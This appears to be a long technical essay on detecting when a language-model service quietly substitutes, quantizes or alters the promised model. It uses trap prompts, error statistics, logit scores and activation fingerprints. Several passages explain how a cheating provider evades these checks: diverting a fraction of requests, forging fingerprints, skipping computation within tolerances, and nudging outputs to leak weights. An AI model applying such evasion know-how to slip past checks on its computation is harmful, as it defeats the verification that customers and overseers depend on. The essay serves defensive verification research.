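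Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They sent 100 ordinary chat requests with greedy decoding, and none of the outputs matched exactly. They attribute this to GPU computation and to differences in the providers' algorithms, but did not separate the two causes. Rounding may not be the whole explanation. If rounding were the only difference and each request still had a 5 percent chance of matching, all 100 would fail only about 0.6 percent of the time. Either the replies were long enough to make a match very rare, or something else differed, such as the number format or the exact prompt.

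The prompt can change without anyone intending it. Software places a customer's message inside a chat template, a wrapper that may include standing instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change caused up to 37.6 percent of prompts to produce differences that looked like hardware variation. An auditor who computes the expected answer a week before sending the trap would have the same problem with this model unless the date is fixed.

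### The cost of accusing after one difference

If 2 percent of an honest provider's answers differ from the reference answers (q = 0.02), an auditor who accuses the provider after any mismatch raises a false alarm in 44 percent of audits with 29 traps and 69 percent of audits with 58. Resending a failed trap doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the type of GPU caused the mismatch, the trap will probably fail again. If the batch size caused it, the trap may pass the second time, but so may a trap that failed because the provider uses a substitute model for only some requests.

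Whether q is anywhere near 2 percent depends largely on the length of the answers. Chu and colleagues tested five open models on two sets of maths problems and one set of programming problems, changing only the batch size. Before a reply had diverged, between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens changed, depending on the model and the problem set. If every token carried the same independent risk, these rates would lead to the following false alarms:

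| Length of each answer | One honest answer differs | At least one of 29 honest answers differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.3–1.3% | 8–32% |
| 5 tokens | 1.5–6% | 35–85% |
| 20 tokens | 6–23% | 82–99.9% |
| 100 tokens | 26–73% | over 99.9% |

Karvonen and colleagues report that more than 98 percent of tokens matched between the provider's copy and the verifier's. If each token independently had a 98 percent chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full only about 13 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

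The 13 percent figure is only a rough guide, because the risk of a changed token varies widely between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts produce answers with no near-ties between possible next tokens, and in answers to the other half each token has a 4 percent chance of changing. The average agreement per token is still 98 percent, but about 51 percent of 100-token answers match in full, because the answers without near-ties always match. The 13 percent figure is therefore likely to be too low for a varied set of prompts, and far too high for a prompt that produces a near-tie in the first few words of its answer.

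To measure agreement, Karvonen and colleagues gave the verifier the provider's text up to each token, with the same random seed, and checked which token it would choose next. Even after a disagreement, the verifier continued from the provider's text. If each copy of the model had continued from its own text, the two outputs would have diverged after the first difference, and far fewer than 98 percent of their tokens would have matched.

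Cooper and colleagues made a better estimate by measuring both the margins and the rounding shifts. For small margins, they found that the share of tokens with a margin below x was roughly ρx, where ρ (rho) was between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. A shift of size s can reverse the order only if the margin is smaller than s, and it does so only if it works against the leading token, which happens about half the time. The chance that a token changes is therefore roughly

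p = ½ρs.

The median shift between GPUs in BF16 was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, the chance p of a change at each token is about 0.3 percent. If changes are independent, a 500-token reply has a 79 percent chance of containing at least one. For each combination of model, question set and method where some replies differed, the share that would differ was also predicted from the full range of measured margins and shifts. The median prediction was 1.5 times the observed rate. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the disagreement, but not by enough to make exact matching reliable for long replies.

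Shorter answers reduce false alarms but let more cheating through. For the two 8-billion-weight models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, honest copies on different GPUs and software matched the reference on about 99 percent of tokens. Copies compressed to 8 bits matched on about 97 percent, and copies compressed to 4 bits on about 92 percent. If mismatches on different tokens were independent, an auditor would need 36 tokens for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mismatch from the 4-bit copy, but an honest copy would also produce at least one about 30 percent of the time. For the 8-bit copy, the auditor would need 99 tokens, and the false-alarm rate would be 63 percent. These figures are the same however the tokens are divided among traps.

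Counting exact matches can make a compressed model look more faithful than an honest one. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, an honest copy running on different software from the reference matched it on 95 percent of tokens, while a copy with 8-bit weights running on the same software as the reference matched on 97 percent.

### Labels, short answers and raw scores

Whether an honest answer matches exactly depends as much on the form of the output as on its length. An image classifier's top label usually scores well above the next one, so small numerical differences rarely change it. Exact matching on labels therefore raises few false alarms, but it also catches few subtle cheats.

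Short text is in between. The height of a hill takes only a few tokens, and an auditor can ignore harmless variations such as "1,412 m" and "1,412 metres" by comparing only the number, but the digits can still change. An obscure fact is useful for telling models apart but may make an especially fragile trap, because the model may assign nearly equal probabilities to different digits.

Numerical scores are the least suitable for exact matching. In the 16-bit formats that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, going from a single text to a batch of 32 changed the margin at about half of all positions but changed the preferred token at fewer than 1 percent of them. An auditor who demanded identical scores would accuse almost every honest provider within a few tokens. But scores show how large a difference is, so they are much more useful once the auditor allows some tolerance. The IBM rule applied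 the strictest possible comparison to this kind of output. When exact comparison is impossible because the supplier's model is a black box, Canim and colleagues suggested comparing overall accuracy instead, which tolerates rounding but is too coarse to detect a lightly compressed model.

### How volunteer computing dealt with honest differences

Volunteer computing projects had the same problem well before language-model services did. BOINC, a platform that grew out of SETI@home, lets a project send copies of a job to several volunteers and compare their results. The volunteers' computers have different processors and operating systems, so honest results can differ in the last digits. A project that required results to match bit for bit would reject good work.

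One solution was fuzzy comparison, in which a project accepts two results if they differ by less than a set amount. This works when rounding differences stay small, but it fails for some simulations, such as those of moving molecules, where tiny differences grow until two honest runs end in quite different states.

For such jobs, BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy. Once the server has sent the first copy of a job to a volunteer's computer, it sends the other copies only to computers of the same class. It defines the classes by operating system and, in a finer version, also by processor type. Computers in the same class should round the same way, so the server can again compare results bit for bit.

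Small numerical differences can grow into large ones in a language model's text, as they do in the simulation of moving molecules. The model's logits stay close, as the results of the stable computations do, as long as both copies are continuing the same text. Fuzzy comparison is therefore better suited to comparing logits, or to checking a reply one token at a time, than to measuring how different two finished texts are.

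An auditor can imitate homogeneous redundancy by running the reference on the same hardware as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues found that with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 97 percent of tokens agreed when the provider used an A100 GPU and the verifier used an H200. Nearly 100 percent agreed when both used an H200 and the same software. For the two smaller models, which have no separate experts, agreement stayed at about 99 percent whether or not the GPUs matched.

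Volunteers' computers also report their processor and operating system to BOINC's server. An auditor usually lacks this information about a commercial provider, which may not disclose its GPUs and may use several types at once. Even an auditor who knew the exact GPU could not recreate the batch, because the other requests in it belong to other customers.

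## How can a test allow for honest variation and still catch cheating?

An auditor who can't prevent honest mismatches can estimate how many to expect, and accuse the provider only when there are clearly more. This is a hypothesis test. The auditor chooses a number to summarise the evidence, works out what values it would take if the provider were honest, and sets a threshold that an honest provider would rarely reach. The simplest number is the count of failed traps.

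### Counting failures

Take the earlier example of a provider that substitutes a fifth of its answers, half of which fail (c = 0.2, d = 0.5), and suppose that an honest answer fails a trap 2 percent of the time (q = 0.02). The cheat's genuine answers still fail at the honest rate, so its overall failure rate is

(1 − c)q + cd = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116.

Out of 100 traps, an honest provider fails two on average, and the cheat fails between 11 and 12. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly j failures in k traps follows the binomial formula,

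[k! / (j! (k − j)!)] pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ,

where p is 0.02 for the honest provider and 0.116 for the cheat. Adding up these chances gives the error rates for each possible threshold with 100 traps:

| Accuse at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure or more | 87% | under 0.001% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 0.7% |
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 2% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 5% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 9% |

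Six is a sensible threshold here, though an auditor who plans to publish accusations might prefer seven or eight.

If honest answers never failed, 29 traps would catch this cheat 95 percent of the time. With q, the honest failure rate, at 2 percent, 29 traps are too few at any threshold. Accusing at two or more failures gives 11 percent false alarms and 13 percent misses, while accusing at three or more gives 2 percent false alarms and 33 percent misses. Honest variation roughly triples the number of traps the auditor needs.

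Rarer cheating takes far more traps to detect. A provider that substitutes one request in a hundred fails 2.48 percent of traps, compared with 2 percent for an honest provider. To tell those rates apart with 5 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses, the auditor needs about 10,000 traps, compared with 598 if honest answers never failed. The extra failures from cheating grow in proportion to the number of traps, while chance fluctuations in the honest failures grow with its square root. When the substitution rate c is small, halving it therefore quadruples the number of traps needed, but would only double it if honest answers never failed. Auditors gain a lot by reducing the honest failure rate q, which they can do mainly through their choice of inputs.

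### When honest failures occur together

The binomial calculation assumes that honest failures are independent, but a single cause, such as the type of GPU or the version of the serving software, can make many traps fail at once.

Suppose 60 percent of honest providers use the same set-up as the auditor and never fail a trap, while the other 40 percent use different software and fail 5 percent of them. The average failure rate is still 2 percent, so an auditor who knew only the average would again accuse a provider at six failures in 100. But providers in the second group would reach six failures 38 percent of the time, which makes the false-alarm rate across all honest providers 15 percent, ten times the rate in the table. A 5 percent failure rate is realistic for one-token answers, since Karvonen and colleagues found that two honest copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on different software disagreed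 about that often.

Sending more traps makes this worse. With 1,000 traps, the auditor would set the threshold at about 30 failures, and providers in the second group, who average 50, would almost always exceed it. The auditor can measure each provider's failure rate more precisely with the extra traps, but still can't tell whether a rate of 5 percent comes from cheating or from different software.

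The auditor could instead set the threshold for the least reliable set-up that it considers honest. If that set-up fails 5 percent of the time, accusing at 11 or more failures in 100 falsely accuses it about 1 percent of the time. But this threshold leaves room to cheat for a provider that has the same set-up as the auditor, because its genuine answers never fail. If it substitutes answers to a fifth of requests and half of those answers fail, it averages only ten failures and escapes 58 percent of the time.

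Failures can also cluster in time. If an auditor sends 100 traps within a minute, they may all run under the same server load. A software update halfway through an audit can change the failure rate for every later trap. Spreading the traps out over time helps too, as does treating those sent together as a single observation.

### Measuring the size of each mismatch

A count of mismatched tokens gives a near-tie the same weight as a token that the promised model would almost never choose. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), uses a score that distinguishes the two. It also works on randomly sampled text, as long as the auditor knows the provider's random seed and sampling procedure.

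Much of the software that serves language models samples with a procedure called the Gumbel-Max trick. It draws a random number gᵢ for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds it to the token's logit:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

The software then returns the token with the highest z. Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. With the same seed, the reference can add the same random numbers to its own logits, so any remaining disagreement must come from the logits.

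The reference again reads the provider's own text up to each token. The score is the gap between the reference's choice and the token that the provider returned:

δ = z(expected token) − z(returned token).

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with logits 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0, and at temperature 1 the seed might give them random numbers of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1. The totals are 5.3, 5.4 and 2.1, so the reference expects the second token. If the provider returned the second token, the score is 0. If it returned the first, the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned the third, the score is 3.3, which is very hard to explain by rounding. Under greedy decoding, the temperature T is zero, so no seed is needed, and the score is how far the returned token's logit falls below the reference's highest logit.

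Some scores are infinite. Many services sample only from the likeliest tokens, and the returned token may not be on the reference's list. This can happen honestly when rounding moves a token on or off the end of the list. In one honest set-up with the model Qwen3-8B, it happened to about five tokens in 10,000. Token-DiFR therefore clips the scores, replacing any score above a cap Δ_max with the cap. It then averages over n tokens:

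S = (1/n) Σⱼ min(δⱼ, Δ_max).

The auditor accuses the provider if S exceeds a threshold τ (tau). Choosing the cap well could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. Setting it at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally worked well for detecting quantization. A higher cap was better for rare bugs, which show up as a few very large scores.

The distance adds information because honest mismatches are mostly near-ties. With Qwen3-8B, one honest token in a thousand scored above 0.21, but when the model's weights were in a 4-bit format, one token in a hundred scored above 1.36.

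Karvonen and colleagues report detection as AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from an altered set-up scores higher than a random batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also give a stricter version that counts only thresholds with less than 1 percent false alarms, on a scale where guessing still gives about 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the stricter figure second:

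| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

(The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing them in 8 bits saves memory.)

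The method detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but an auditor who must keep false alarms below 1 percent should look at the stricter figure of 0.977, and would do better with 1,000 tokens. The batches also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because each one mixes tokens drawn at random from 2,000 prompts. A single 300-token reply may contain unusually many or few near-ties, so 300 tokens from many short traps are better evidence than 300 from one long answer.

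An auditor without the seed can instead use cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the returned tokens, where p is the probability that the reference gives each one. Cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization, and a cheating provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. Quantization tends to make the returned text less probable under the reference, while a lower temperature makes it more probable. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of quantized copies of Llama 3.1 8B until the two effects cancelled, cross-entropy did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized copies because the seed leaves few acceptable choices for each token.

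Few customers can currently use the seeded version, because the provider has to accept seeds and disclose exactly how its software uses them. Some speed-up techniques also complicate the test. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, so the auditor would also need a record of which tokens came from which step. The greedy version requires none of this, and Karvonen and colleagues have tried it on commercial services.

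### Who decides what counts as honest?

The auditor sets the threshold τ using a calibration set of outputs from configurations it knows to be honest. It scores these outputs against the reference, groups them into batches of the size it will use in the audit, and picks a threshold that only the permitted share of honest batches exceeds. A score below the honest range means only that the provider's set-up resembles the reference more closely than most, so it is no cause for suspicion.

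Karvonen and colleagues built their calibration set from A100 and H200 GPUs, each used singly and in groups of four, and from two programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. For the two 8-billion-weight models, the choice of configurations made almost no difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average scores before clipping, leaving out infinite ones, show a serious overlap:

| Configuration of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Honest? | Average score |
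|---|---|---|
| H200, vLLM (same as the reference) | Yes | 0.00 |
| A100, vLLM | Yes | 0.02 |
| H200, Hugging Face | Yes | 0.06 |
| Temperature 1.1 | No | 0.00 |
| 8-bit cache | No | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | No | 0.05 |

When the provider's hardware and software matched the reference, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. Pooling the A100 and H200 results widened the range of honest results so much that the temperature change fell within it. Adding the Hugging Face results made the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well. The test still detected 4-bit weights, probably in part because the 4-bit copy returned far more tokens that were not on the reference's list. The averages above exclude those tokens.

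Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face results from their main calibration set because they differed from the reference as much as an 8-bit cache did. This choice is reasonable, but it isn't purely statistical. A provider that runs the right weights on that software would fail the test. A customer who wanted only the right weights would call this a false alarm, but one who wanted outputs as close as possible to the reference might be glad to know. Karvonen and colleagues leave the decision to the user, which seems right, but the auditor should then publish the accepted configurations along with any accusation.

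They also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold. The auditor runs a single reference and a copy of it with a small alteration that the auditor is willing to tolerate, such as an 8-bit cache. It accuses only providers that deviate from the reference more than the altered copy does. This avoids collecting every honest configuration, but by design the test cannot detect the tolerated alteration.

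The size of the calibration set limits what an auditor can claim about false alarms. If n independent honest tests produce no false alarms, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such tests can support a claimed rate of about 0.3 percent, but not a rate of one in a million. Tests on the same few models and machines are also not fully independent. An auditor who could predict the provider's rounding exactly, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes, would not need a calibration set.

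### Flagging requests before counting them

An average score can hide cheating on a portion of requests. Suppose a provider's machines match the reference, so its genuine answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B score almost zero. If it sent 40 percent of requests to a 4-bit copy that scores 0.05, its overall average would be 0.02, the same as an honest provider's on A100s. Infinite scores would reduce the share of requests it could divert undetected, but that share would still be large.

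To avoid this, an auditor can judge each request by distance and then count the suspicious ones. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for services that cooperate. For each reply, the provider publishes a cryptographic code that commits it to its logits, so it can't change them later. An auditor posing as a customer then reveals itself and demands proof of how far those logits were from the ones a 32-bit copy of the model would produce. The copy must use the same tokens and experts that the provider's model chose, so a near-tie can't make the two computations diverge.

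The distance at each token is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It runs from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. For a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of tokens in BF16, 1.7 percent in an 8-bit format, and 11 percent when the 8-billion-weight version replaced it. The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens exceed a limit such as 0.1.

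Guo and colleagues set the limits so that the test rarely flags honest requests, by their estimate fewer than one in 100,000. With these limits, it flags only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of 8-bit requests, depending on the model and the questions, but 42 to 99 percent of requests answered by a smaller model. The auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and accuses the provider if the test flags four or more. An honest provider would face a false alarm on fewer than one day in ten million. If a cheating provider uses the 8-bit format for a tenth of its requests and the test flags one in a hundred of those, it averages three flags a day. It reaches four on about 35 percent of days, so it has almost no chance of going a month without being accused.

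The weak point is the estimated false-flag rate of one in 100,000. Guo and colleagues tested only thousands of requests and saw no false flags, so they fitted a curve to the most extreme honest results and extrapolated. On their own, three thousand requests without a false flag would rule out only rates above about one in a thousand. At that rate, an honest provider would also average three flags a day, and the test could not distinguish it from the cheat. False flags that come in groups would cause the same problem here as with simple traps.

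### Fingerprints of the computation

A matching token gives Token-DiFR little evidence, because even 4-bit copies match the reference on more than nine tokens in ten. A provider willing to send extra data can supply better evidence from its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes before its logits, because these change at almost every token when the model changes. Each layer may have thousands of activations, so the provider sends a compressed version, or fingerprint, which the auditor compares with one from the reference.

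*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small values more, sometimes turning them into exact zeros. It stores the values as the coefficients of a polynomial, so their positions don't need to be listed separately. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations.

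The auditor recomputes the activations and compares them under fixed tolerances. Ong and colleagues tested three models on different GPUs and with different software. They had no false alarms and caught every substituted model and every altered prompt. But the tolerances were generous. In the honest comparisons, at most 28 of the 128 values had the wrong exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale), while the test allowed up to 90. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between BF16 and an 8-bit format is small, and that telling them apart may require the auditor to match the provider's hardware and software.

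Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations in a different way. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate a random matrix P with only a few rows, and each multiplies its list of activations a by it. Every number in the fingerprint Pa is then a weighted sum of all the activations. The distance between two fingerprints,

‖Pa − Pâ‖,

where â is the reference's list, is roughly proportional to the distance between the full lists. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens gave an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights, where Token-DiFR needed about 300.

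Honest variation also limits fingerprints. Detecting an 8-bit cache in that model with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to send 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much, when the provider used an A100 instead.

A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the promised model over the text, but not that the promised model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a small model, feed the finished text to the large one, and send the resulting activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that having to run the large model removes the financial incentive to do this. That seems too strong, because reading a finished text is several times faster than generating it, which is also what keeps auditing costs low. If the small model costs a tenth as much as honest generation and the reading costs a quarter, the provider still saves 65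 percent. Token-DiFR would catch this, since many of the small model's tokens would differ from those the reference model would generate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

### Tolerances derived from rounding error

The tolerances described so far all come from observation, so an unfamiliar but honest machine may exceed them. An auditor can instead calculate how large rounding errors could be. *TAO* (called NAO in its first version) does this separately for each operator, a single step such as a matrix multiplication. The models it tests have 1,000 to 5,000 operators.

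Under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, each addition or multiplication gives the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size. In the 32-bit format FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If a computer adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ one after another, the error in the total is at most

γ Σ|xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 4,097 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This worst case requires nearly every rounding error to shift the sum in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and γ shrinks to about 4u√(n − 1), or 0.000015, with at least 99.93 percent confidence. Even this bound is usually far too generous, because it adds up the numbers' absolute values, while the positive and negative numbers in a real sum largely cancel.

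Carrying the bounds through thousands of operators would make them too wide to be useful, so *TAO* checks each operator on inputs that both sides accept. A challenger who recomputes an answer and finds too large a difference opens a dispute. The provider splits its computation into segments, and the challenger picks the first segment whose output differs too much. They repeat this process on the chosen segment until a single operator remains. With two segments per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

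*TAO* also sets tolerances from observed differences. It ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and compared the results for every pair of GPUs. For each operator, it recorded the distribution of differences, took the largest values across all pairs and inputs, and tripled them for safety. For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the observed errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds.

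The calculated bound needs no calibration set and applies to any machine that follows the arithmetic standard. The observed tolerance is much stricter, but somebody has to decide whether an operator exceeded it, and *TAO* gives this job to a committee with an honest majority. An honest run on a new GPU or software library can also exceed the observed tolerance, which then needs updating. The experiments used FP32, and services that run in 16-bit or 8-bit formats would need a wider calculated bound and a wider observed tolerance.

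In *TAO*, the model's owner publishes the tolerances, and since the weights are public, anyone can repeat the calibration. Song uses cryptographic proofs to apply tolerances to single operators in closed models, and has the provider commit to both the tolerances and its weights in advance. Song's tolerances rejected no honest result in 1.85 million blocks of computation across five models, in the number formats that services use. But a customer without the weights can't repeat that calibration, and the provider benefits from wide tolerances.

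### What a cheat can do within the tolerance

Every tolerance leaves some cheating undetected, and an auditor can often estimate how much. In the test where six failures in 100 lead to an accusation, a provider that substitutes its answers to about one request in 13 has an even chance of passing if half of the substituted answers fail.

*TAO* tested whether an attacker who knew its tolerances could exploit them to change a model's output. The attack added small errors to many operators at once, using an optimisation method to find errors that would make the model choose a particular wrong output. Under the worst-case bounds, it succeeded in 6 to 13 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B, depending on how unlikely the wrong token initially was, and in 15 to 59 percent on BERT-large. The tighter calculated bounds cut success to between 0.6 and 2.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and to zero for BERT-large. Under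 the observed tolerances, every attack failed, even with the tolerances tripled, and 1,000 honest inputs per model produced no false alarms.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular word, and only wants to change the text where the top two tokens are nearly tied, may have more freedom than the zero success rate suggests. The attacks tested aimed for tokens picked at random from different parts of the vocabulary, and even the easiest group typically started about 18 logits behind the leading token. The failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed that gap by about 0.8 logits. That would be enough to swap the top two tokens wherever they are less than 0.8 logits apart, which could easily be several percent of positions.

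Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measure this kind of freedom by how much secret information a compromised server could leak through its choices between acceptable tokens. They find that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Token-DiFR-style test leaves the server less than 0.5 percent of the capacity to leak information that it would have without the test.

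Nudging tokens saves a provider no money, and finding the right errors takes far more computation than answering honestly. The greater concern is whether a provider that wants to cut costs can run a cheaper computation and stay within the tolerance. Song identifies two ways to do this. The system checks a random sample of the computation and accepts a limited share of bad results, so at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply. A stricter setting closes most of this gap, but the proofs then need several times the resources.

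The other way, skipping part of the input, is harder to prevent. When a model processes a long text, it gives most earlier tokens very little weight, so a provider can save work by ignoring the least important ones. If their combined effect is smaller than ordinary rounding error, a test that allows for honest rounding cannot detect the omission. Longer texts allow more savings, so the provider can save the most on the requests that cost it the most.

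## Which inputs make good traps?

A good trap fails when the provider has altered the model and passes when it hasn't. These aims conflict because rounding errors and altered weights affect a model's output in much the same way. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, and a numerical error turns the answer from 6 into 6.06. Exact arithmetic with a weight of 2.02 would have given the same result. So if the answer to an input changes easily when someone alters the weights, it will also tend to change when the provider switches to a different GPU.

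A very insensitive input, such as a question about a common fact, almost never causes a false alarm, but it also detects almost no cheating. The most useful inputs have intermediate sensitivity, and the best level depends on how much larger the alteration is than the rounding.

### Using gradients to find sensitive inputs

In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) tried to make inputs as sensitive as possible to changes in the model. They imagined a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud service and later wants to check that nobody has changed it. The customer still has the original weights but sees only the cloud copy's outputs. Ordinary photographs are poor traps here because an attacker could add a backdoor that makes a face-recognition model misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses but leaves its answers to other photographs unchanged.

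Let f₁ to fᵣ be the model's outputs for an input x, and let W be its weights. If someone changes the weights by a small amount Δw, output i changes by approximately

(∂fᵢ/∂W) · Δw.

The gradient ∂fᵢ/∂W lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The customer doesn't know Δw, but a larger gradient generally means a larger change in the output. He and colleagues therefore defined an input's sensitivity as

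S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²,

which is the sum of the squared gradients over all outputs and weights.

The search starts from an ordinary image. At each step, it calculates how S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and adjusts the pixels to increase S. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image differs too much from the original. In the experiments, W included only the last layer's weights, because all the known attacks changed that layer.

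For a classifier that chooses between two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, S is proportional to p²(1 − p)². This is largest when both probabilities are 50 percent, and about 640 times smaller when they are 99 percent and 1 percent. Maximising S therefore tends to move an image towards a tie, where rounding can most easily change its label. The search doesn't always reach a tie. In one of the experiments, the top label's probability still rounded to 100 percent for most images.

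A single sensitive image can miss a change. If one of the network's units, or neurons, outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights on its outgoing connections don't affect the answer. He and colleagues therefore generated 100 candidate images and selected a few to activate as many neurons as possible, each time adding the image that activated the most neurons not yet covered. In one example, ten images covered 80.5 percent of 4,096 neurons.

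They then tested the images on altered classifiers, and counted an alteration as detected if at least one answer differed from the original model's. These are the detection rates for a backdoor in a face-recognition model, a traffic-sign model altered to misread stop signs, and an object classifier whose weights had been compressed from 32 bits to 8:

| Sensitive images | Backdoor, top label | Stop signs, top label | Compression, top label | Compression, top three labels |
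|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 50.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 84.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.99% | 95.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

By comparison, two ordinary traffic-sign images detected the altered stop-sign model only 10.6 percent of the time. When the service returned three labels instead of one, a single sensitive image detected every alteration in the table, because a small shift can change the second or third label as well as the first. Adding the top label's probability, rounded to two decimal places, didn't improve the detection of compression with one image.

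In a later conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), He and colleagues claimed a detection rate above 99.95 percent with fewer than ten images, and guaranteed zero false positives. The guarantee assumes that an unchanged model always returns the same output. They ran their experiments on one server with one GPU, so this assumption had little chance to fail.

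The method might also have produced no false alarms on other machines, because a single rounding in FP32 changes a number by at most 0.000006 percent. Storing weights at 256 evenly spaced levels, as a simple 8-bit scheme does, can shift a weight by up to 0.4 percent of the largest weight. But a single rounding in BF16 can also change a number by up to 0.4 percent, so an auditor using the same method on a BF16 model could not count on zero false alarms.

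### Border inputs

The gradient search needs the model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models. It also adjusts pixels by tiny amounts, while a text prompt can only change by whole tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems with Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's most likely output. The auditor finds such prompts by querying the service and later checks whether its answers to them have changed.

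Their theory explains why ties are so useful at low temperatures. It compares how far a small change in the weights moves the token probabilities with how much the observed answers vary by chance. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen. Let p be the leading token's probability, T the temperature, and g the rate at which the margin changes as the weights change. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is then

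SNR² = p(1 − p)g² / T².

(For a full vocabulary, the variance of the logits' rates of change, weighted by the token probabilities, replaces p(1 − p)g².) To detect a given small change, the best possible test needs a number of samples proportional to 1/SNR².

If the two tokens are exactly tied, p is one half at every temperature, so SNR² is g²/(4T²) and grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads by a margin m, the other's probability shrinks roughly as exp(−m/T), which falls much faster than T², so SNR² approaches zero. With g = 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduces SNR² from about 0.25 to 0.00002 if the margin is 0.2, but raises it from 0.25 to 2,500 if the tokens are tied. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition. At a tie, a small change escapes detection only if it moves all the tied logits by the same amount, which is extremely rare.

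If logits could take any value, exact ties would almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they found to limited precision, which can round two slightly different logits to the same number, and to variation between runs. Greedy decoding software usually breaks an exact tie the same way every time, so a service that alternates between two answers at temperature 0 is probably rounding differently from one request to the next. B3IT records this benign variation as part of the service's normal behaviour.

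To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts at temperature 0, up to three times each, and keeps any prompt that produces more than one first token. If a prompt is evenly split, meaning two first tokens are equally likely, three tries reveal it 75 percent of the time. If a share f of prompts are evenly split, and the auditor moves on as soon as two answers differ, finding one takes 4/f − 2/3 requests on average, or about 400 if f is 1 percent. Allowing only two tries takes slightly more requests on average, and allowing four takes fewer only if f is above 75 percent. In laboratory tests with 20,000 prompts per model, nine open models had between 105 and 1,182 border inputs each, and Chauvin and colleagues also found some on most of the commercial services they searched.

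The auditor then records the normal mix of answers by sending each border input perhaps 50 times. To check the service later, the auditor sends the same inputs again and compares the two sets of answers. The simplest test reports a change if a token appears in one set but not the other. Three new answers are too few for this test, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25 percent chance of returning the same one all three times, which the test would wrongly report as a change. With ten new answers, the chance falls to 0.2 percent.

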